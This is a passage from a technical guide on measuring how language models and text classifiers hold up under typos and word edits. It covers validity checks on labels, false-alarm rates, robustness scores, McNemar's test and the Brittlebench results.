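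The samples also differ. With six source texts, one unusual text can shift the average by up to 17 percentage points. Tran acknowledges that the sample is too small to rank individual edits. The perturber results cover more kinds of edit, some of them riskier than those in *Brittlebench*. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most.

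Tran tested whether the judge could recognise bad edits. It accepted only 15% of the edits designed to change the content, compared with 67% of those meant to be safe. But it made at least one clear mistake, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is a different question.

The 99.8% for *Brittlebench* is probably too high. Three experts also judged 35 pairs for each combination, or 840 in all. They agreed with one another 89.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. If each had rejected only 0.2% of the pairs, any two of them would have agreed at least 99.6% of the time, so the experts must have rejected many more.

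Their agreement with GPT-5 was 94.0%, which leaves about 50 disagreements in 840 pairs. Because GPT-5 almost never rejected a pair, nearly all of these must be pairs that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. The experts' failure rate would then be about 6%, or roughly thirty times GPT-5's. (This assumes that the agreement figure covers all 840 pairs and the simple question of whether each edit was safe.)

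Both GPT-5 and the experts saw the original questions. At the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of getting typos, so some questions may have been hard to read without the original. Relabelling, where people answer the edited questions without seeing the originals, would test this directly.

### Filtering with a similarity score

A similarity score needs no raters once the tester has chosen a threshold. The program rejects an edit if the embeddings of the original and edited texts are too far apart, as TextFooler's sentence filter does. But a short edit barely changes the embedding of a long text, even if it reverses the meaning. Embeddings of single words can also be misleading. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, found that BERT's embeddings for "accept" and "reject" had a similarity of 0.85, and those for "Tom" and "Jack" 0.98, where 1 is the maximum.

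AEON, the filter they built, pays extra attention to the edited words. It finds each place where the two texts differ and takes a window of about five tokens around it. It then compares the windows as well as the whole texts:

similarity = 0.1 × lowest window score + 0.2 × average window score + 0.7 × whole-text score.

The windows also help with words that have several senses. For example, a search program changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in. The two words are synonyms in a legal context, but the surrounding words show that this is the wrong sense.

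A second score measures how natural the edited text is. AEON hides one token at a time, uses BERT to estimate the hidden token's probability, then combines the lowest and the average of these probabilities. This is useful for synonym swaps but makes little sense for typos, since a misspelt word is expected to be improbable.

AEON scores naturalness and similarity separately because an edited sentence can read well but no longer mean the same thing. A program changed "powerful" to "terrible" in the film review phrase "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". The edited phrase just passed the naturalness threshold, but its similarity score was 0.58, far below the 0.87 required for sentiment, so AEON rejected it.

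Huang and colleagues set a different similarity threshold for each task, because the same edit can preserve the label in one task and change it in another. Replacing "at home" with "at cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" leaves the sentiment positive. But if the task is to decide whether "I went out for the movie" follows from the sentence, the edit changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

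To test the filter, they collected edits that had apparently exposed errors in BERT classifiers and asked people to check 500 of them. Of these edits, 71% changed the meaning and 44% changed the correct label. At least 27% therefore changed the meaning but not the label, so a filter that removes every edit that changes the meaning will also discard many fair tests.

Filtering reduced the share of reported errors that were false alarms from 44.0% to 26.2%, which saves a lot of reading. The improvement may be smaller on new data, because the thresholds seem to have been chosen using the same 500 cases. The lower rate also doesn't show how many valid tests the filter removed.

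### False alarms among the failures

The 44% false-alarm rate is not directly comparable with the 6% failure rate implied by the *Brittlebench* experts, because Huang and colleagues sampled only edits that had changed a prediction, while the experts sampled from all edits. Invalid edits are more common among those that change a prediction, as was also the case with searched synonyms.

Even when edits are random, invalid ones can make up a much larger share of the apparent failures than of all edits. If 3% of edits are invalid and all of them change the prediction, while only 6% of the valid ones do, about a third of the apparent failures are false alarms. A tester who knows that 97% of the edits are valid still needs to read each failure before trusting it.

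Cho and colleagues checked 967 failures by hand and found a similar proportion of false alarms, 38%. Their tests also included edits that should change the answer, and some of those edits had changed too little. Earlier studies of language software they reviewed reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%.

In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the program comparing the outputs treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers. Sentence comparison, which has three fixed labels, didn't have this problem, so text classifiers should be easier to test in this respect.

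Repeating a failed test does not show that the failure is genuine. When Cho and colleagues ran failed tests ten times, 21% of the genuine failures occurred every time, compared with 46% of those caused by an invalid edit. This is expected because a model should consistently give a new answer if the edit has changed the question. Keeping only the failures that recur helps remove random changes of output, but it makes invalid edits a larger share of the remaining failures.

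### A checking procedure

These results suggest a procedure that uses people for the label and cheaper methods to decide what they should read.

1. Write down what decides the label in this task, and block edits that are likely to change it. For sentiment, this means protecting negations; for question types, it means protecting question words.

2. Draw a random sample for each kind of edit and each severity. If 100 texts contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 35 texts, it could be almost 9%.

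3. Mix in unedited texts and some edits that deliberately change the label. The unedited texts show how often people disagree with the gold labels, and the deliberate changes show whether they are reading carefully. No rater should see two versions of the same text.

4. Ask at least two people to label each text without the original, the gold label or the model's prediction, and allow "can't tell". For named-entity recognition, they should mark the names and choose the types themselves. Technical texts need raters who know the subject.

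5. Read the failures separately, all of them if possible. Label the edited text first, then compare it with the original to find out what went wrong. If people give a new label but say that the meaning is unchanged, check again. Huang and colleagues found 66 such contradictions in their 500 cases and had two experienced researchers review them.

6. Use a language model or a similarity score for the remaining texts only after testing it on the ones that people have labelled. The useful figure is the share of known bad edits that it catches. A judge that accepts everything will agree with people 94% of the time if 6% of the edits are bad, and it will catch none of them.

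7. Correct the label where a new one clearly applies, and discard the text where none does. Remove the original along with each discarded edit, so that both accuracy figures cover the same texts, and report how many were discarded for each kind of edit.

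## Turning changed predictions into a robustness score

After checking the labels, a tester turns two sets of predictions into a score. The score depends heavily on how many edited versions of each text the tester makes, and on whether they are picked at random or by a search program.

### Average, worst-case and search scores

| Score | How the tester gets it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | Makes random edits and compares accuracy before and after | How much accuracy ordinary noise would cost |
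| Worst-case accuracy | Makes several versions of each text and counts the text as correct only if the model gets all of them right | How often the model is right whichever version it receives |
| Search success rate | Runs a program that looks for an edit that makes the model wrong | How often someone trying to fool the model could succeed |

Suppose a model labels every original text correctly, and each version of a text has one random edit with a 5% chance of causing an error. Average accuracy drops by 5 points. If the errors are independent, the model labels all ten versions of a text correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, so worst-case accuracy over ten versions is about 60%. If the same 5% of texts fail every time, worst-case accuracy is 95%. The average drop therefore doesn't determine the worst case, and a worst-case score means little without the number of versions. A search for edits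 that cause errors can try hundreds of versions, so it usually gives a lower worst-case accuracy.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measured both ends of this range on one BERT classifier for AG News. They estimated how often putting a given word from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 into a given text could cause an error. For 90.1% of these pairs, the classifier stayed correct wherever the word went. Yet a search that used only the 50 most damaging words succeeded on 82.7% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. If about 10% of the vocabulary can cause an error in an average text, a search has some 3,000 words to choose from and needs only one. (The search also had to keep the text similar to the original, which the 90.1% ignores.)

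Training can improve one score and worsen the other. Xu and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews with random word replacements. The share of harmless pairs improved from 72.7% to 78.1%, but the search success rate also rose, from 73.2% to 92.2%, meaning the classifier became much easier to fool by searching for a harmful edit.

Search success rates are not always comparable either. Xu and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of texts the model originally classified correctly, while *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) divides by all the texts. Ming and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", although their edits to medical articles involved no search.

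If a model gets 900 of 1,000 texts right and a search succeeds on 450 of those 900, the success rate is 50% as a share of the texts the model got right and 45% as a share of all texts. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) subtracts the success rate from 100 to get "adversarial accuracy", which here would be 50% or 55%. But the model's accuracy under the search is 45%, because it was already wrong on 100 texts. The paper also notes that the result depends on how many times the search may query the model, and that there is no established limit.

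### Correcting for invalid edits

A tester who knows the share of invalid edits can work out how misleading an accuracy drop could be.

Let D be the observed drop and q the share of edited texts whose gold label is no longer correct. Suppose the tester gave those texts their correct new labels. The results on all the other texts would stay the same, so accuracy on the edited set could rise or fall by at most q. The drop due to the model therefore lies in the range

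D − q ≤ true drop ≤ D + q.

With D = 13 points and q = 6 points, the true drop is between 7 and 19 points. It is 7 if the model gave every invalid text its correct new label, because those answers were wrongly counted as errors. It is 19 if the model repeated the old label for all of them, because those answers were wrongly counted as correct. A model that labels most of the invalid texts correctly has a true drop below 13.

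The calculation assumes that the original gold labels were correct and that every invalid text has a correct new label. If the tester instead discards the invalid texts, the drop on the remaining ones lies between (D − q)/(1 − q) and (D + q)/(1 − q), which is 7.4 to 20.2 points in this example.

The share q must also come from the same kind of edit at the same severity, and must be a share of all edited texts, not just of the failures. The calculation treats q as exact. If raters found 6 invalid edits in a sample of 100, the true share could easily be from 2% to 13%, which widens the range to 0–26 points. Finding 60 in a sample of 1,000 would narrow it to roughly 5–21 points.

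When a search produces the edits, the tester can multiply its success rate by the share of successful edits that kept the label. In tests by Xu and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded on 72.4% of film reviews, and people judged that 69% of its edits kept the label. That gives a success rate of about 50% for valid edits. The real figure may be higher, because TextFooler stops at its first success and might have found a valid edit by continuing.

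### Changes that cancel out

In Tran's test of confusable words, around fifty of each model's answers to 1,172 science questions changed, but accuracy fell by an average of only 0.85 points, or about ten questions. If all fifty moved between right and wrong, about 30 correct answers became wrong and 20 wrong answers became correct. The edit changed about five times as many answers as the drop in accuracy suggests. One model correctly chose "wind" when asked which of four things is not a form of precipitation, but chose "snow" after the edit changed "of" to "off".

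McNemar's test is a common way to check whether a drop is larger than chance would produce. It uses only the texts on which the model changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the edit had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. With n changes, of which the larger group contains m, the test calculates

p = 2 × P(X ≥ m), where X is the number of heads in n tosses.

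A small p means that a split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. The table shows the test results for the model in the earlier example, which falls from 900 to 885 correct answers out of 1,000, and for a second model with the same drop.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy drop | p, McNemar's test | p, ignoring the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 1.5 points | 0.17 | 0.28 |
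| 16 | 1 | 1.5 points | 0.0003 | 0.28 |

The last column treats the originals and the edited texts as two unrelated samples, so it cannot distinguish the two models. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare two models on lemmatisation and explains that a paired test is more sensitive because it controls for each item's difficulty.

McNemar's test checks whether an edit changes answers more often in one direction than the other, not how many answers it changes. If Tran's fifty changes split 30 to 20, p would be about 0.20, which is not significant. Conversely, in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), editing the prompt changed one model's accuracy at rating breast density by only 1.8 points, but the change was significant. A report should therefore give the number of changes in each direction as well as p.

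The same test can compare two models on the same texts. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small models on sorting requests by what the user wants, such as setting an alarm. On 500 unedited requests to a voice assistant, none of the differences between the five best models was significant. Ranking such models by how much accuracy they lose to typos would be even harder, because each drop combines the uncertainty of two scores.

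### Severity curves

A single drop in accuracy measures robustness at only one severity. A severity curve shows accuracy as the number of edits rises. Desai and colleagues measured an early example in 2020 by deleting one to eight words from film reviews, choosing the words either at random or by LIME's ranking of their importance. The table shows their LSTM's accuracy in percent.

| Reviews and choice of words | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
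|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, random | 89.5 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| Short, LIME | 89.5 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| Long, random | 90.1 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| Long, LIME | 90.1 | 87.1 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 80.8 |

On short reviews, deleting random words lowered accuracy gradually, while deleting words chosen by LIME caused nearly all of the drop within the first three words. The flat stretch after that may come partly from the method. Desai and colleagues skipped any review with too few eligible words, so the results for larger numbers of deletions leave out some of the shortest reviews. A tester should use the same texts at every severity, and preferably keep the earlier edits when adding more.

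The left end of a curve, where few words are edited, usually matters most in practice. Desai and colleagues list typo rates of only 1.8% to 2.9% for three sets of unedited reviews. By contrast, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues put typos in 5% to 30% of words in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). The average accuracy of four open-weight models on four benchmarks fell from 74% on clean text to below 40% at the 30% rate.

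More edits make more labels invalid, so the range from D − q to D + q widens along the curve, and each point needs its own estimate of q.

### What *Brittlebench* found

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* tested two commercial models, GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families of 2024 and 2025. Its main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

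The table shows each model's average accuracy on the unedited questions and the points it lost to five kinds of edit. The prompts included no worked examples.

| Model | Unedited | Typos | Stop words deleted | Extra spaces | Words merged | Words split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
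| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

Larger models' scores did not always drop less. Typos lowered GPT-5's score as much as the smallest Qwen model's, but GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably explains both this drop and why it scored below that model on clean text. The researchers regard its results as a lower bound on its performance on edited questions.

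The typo setting was also severe, with a 50% chance for each word and each character, although the program did not alter mathematical expressions. The merging and splitting settings affected 30% of words, so the columns reflect different amounts of damage.

If about 6% of the edits were invalid, as the experts' disagreements with GPT-5 implied, the true loss from typos would be between 3 and 15 points for GPT-5 and between −2 and 10 for Claude Opus 4.5, so Claude may have lost nothing. These ranges are rough because the 6% covers four kinds of edit together, and the rate for typos alone may be different.

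The choice of benchmarks adds more uncertainty. The researchers repeatedly drew six benchmarks at random, with replacement, from their original six and recalculated each model's largest loss from word-level edits. For GPT-5, whose largest loss came from typos, the 95% interval ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points.

A much simpler edit, adding five quotation marks before and after the text, caused the largest average loss in the main results, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. (Tran's figure of 12% comes from an earlier version of the paper.) The scoring program accepted only an option inside a required tag, so some losses may come from badly formatted answers instead of wrong choices.

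One edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting any change in their order. With typos, the rank correlation between the old and new orders averaged 0.82, where 1 means no change. Three swaps between neighbouring models would give about the same correlation, and some neighbours had nearly equal scores before the edits.

### Item difficulty and sensitivity to edits

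*Brittlebench* also separates two reasons why a model's results vary. Some questions are hard in every version, while others are right in one version and wrong in another. If correct answers count as 1 and wrong answers as 0, then

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions.

The variance between questions reflects their difficulty, while the variance within each question reflects sensitivity to edits. If the model gets a share p of a question's versions right, the within-question variance is p(1 − p). This is 0 when the model gets all the versions right or all of them wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it gets half of them right. The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that lies within questions.

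By this measure, edits accounted for about half the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These edits included paraphrases, added personas and padding, as well as typos and deleted stop words. Each model answered each version only once, so the score also counts ordinary variation between runs as sensitivity. The researchers therefore treat it as an upper bound.

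The score can also be high for a model with few unstable answers, as these two invented models show.

| | Always right | Always wrong | Right half the time | Average accuracy | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 27% |
| Model B | 90% | 0% | 10% | 95.0% | 53% |

Model B has fewer unstable questions, but its score is twice as high because almost nothing else varies. A brittleness score of 50% therefore does not mean that half the answers change.

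The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Sensitivity to edits accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, whereas difficulty mattered more on the other four. The researchers suggest that many models now have similar abilities on these two benchmarks, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing may also contribute on GPQA, since a model that can't work out the answer can easily guess differently each time.

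### Newer models and text classification

Typos still affect newer models. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, on questions about passages, everyday physics, sentence endings and school mathematics. With neighbouring-key typos in 10% of words, its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without extended reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. Swapped letters lowered accuracy by 5.0 and 8.7 points, respectively.

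In these figures, reasoning appears to make typos more harmful, but *Brittlebench* found a small effect in the other direction. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points across typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. The models and tasks differ, so neither result is conclusive. Zhu and colleagues also found that damaged numbers dominated the failures in mathematics. If a typo turned one digit into another, the model may have solved the altered problem correctly.

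*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that single-character typos in 5% of words lowered the score of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, by 4.8 points, from 91.3% to 86.5%. Most of the model's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

None of these drops is a good estimate for a text classifier. A multiple-choice question usually requires knowledge or calculation, and its options change from one question to the next, while a classifier always chooses from the same labels and often needs only the gist of the text. Zhao and colleagues found smaller losses on sentence comparison than on mathematics, which is weak evidence that such differences between tasks affect the size of the drop.

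*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested text classification on the same collection of voice-assistant requests that Ganesh and colleagues used. Software often acts on a prediction only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and leaves the rest to a person. The study set thresholds on clean requests so that at least 95% of the accepted predictions would be correct. Every system met that target on new clean requests but missed it on noisy ones.

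Accuracy alone would not show this problem. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on French text and also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Heavy keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Under heavy edits, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones from the same family, but their Brier scores sometimes worsened by as much or more.

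### When two tools both say "typos"

Recent studies still define typos differently. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) counts only neighbouring-key errors and doubled letters as typos. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tests six keyboard errors separately, including a missed space that joins two words.

| Source | What counts as a typo | How many |
|---|---|---|
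| *Brittlebench* | Simulated typos from the AugLy library | 50% chance per word and per character |
| Zhu and colleagues | A neighbouring key or a swap, scored separately | One in each of 5% to 30% of words |
| *Confidence Is Not a Promise* | A neighbouring key, or a deleted, doubled or swapped letter | 5%, 10% or 20% of words |
| *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* | A neighbouring key or a doubled letter | A set probability per token |
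| *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* | Six errors, scored separately | A fixed share of eligible words, never numbers |

Results can differ even when the definition and rate are the same. Zhu and colleagues report three experiments in which Llama 3.1 8B solved school mathematics problems with neighbouring-key typos in 10% of words. Its accuracy fell by 18 points on 1,000 problems, 5 on 500 and 38 on 100. Chance might explain some of the gap for the smallest sample, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 18 and 5.

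Random typo placement may affect a score less when the score averages many results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) generated its whole benchmark three times with different random choices. A model's average over 25 typo settings changed by at most 0.07 points, while its score on a single setting changed by at most 0.57 points.

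### What a report should state

A reader needs the following details to interpret a robustness score or repeat the test.

- **The model:** its exact version and date, the prompt, the reasoning setting, and how the program read the answer from the output.
- **The texts:** the dataset, the number of texts, and whether every severity used the same ones.
- **The edit:** the tool and its version, the operations it used, the words it protected, and the share of words and characters that it actually changed. Texts that it left unchanged need a separate count.
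- **The label check:** how many edited texts people checked at each severity, how many were invalid, and whether the tester relabelled or discarded them.
- **The paired results:** how many texts stayed right, stayed wrong, became wrong and became right, and how many moved from one wrong label to another. Readers can calculate the accuracy drop, the success rate by either formula and McNemar's test from these counts.
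- **The uncertainty:** the number of random versions and repeated runs, a confidence interval for the drop, and how often answers changed when the model saw the unedited text twice.
- **The worst case or search:** the number of versions per text, or the search program, its similarity limits and the number of times it could consult the model.
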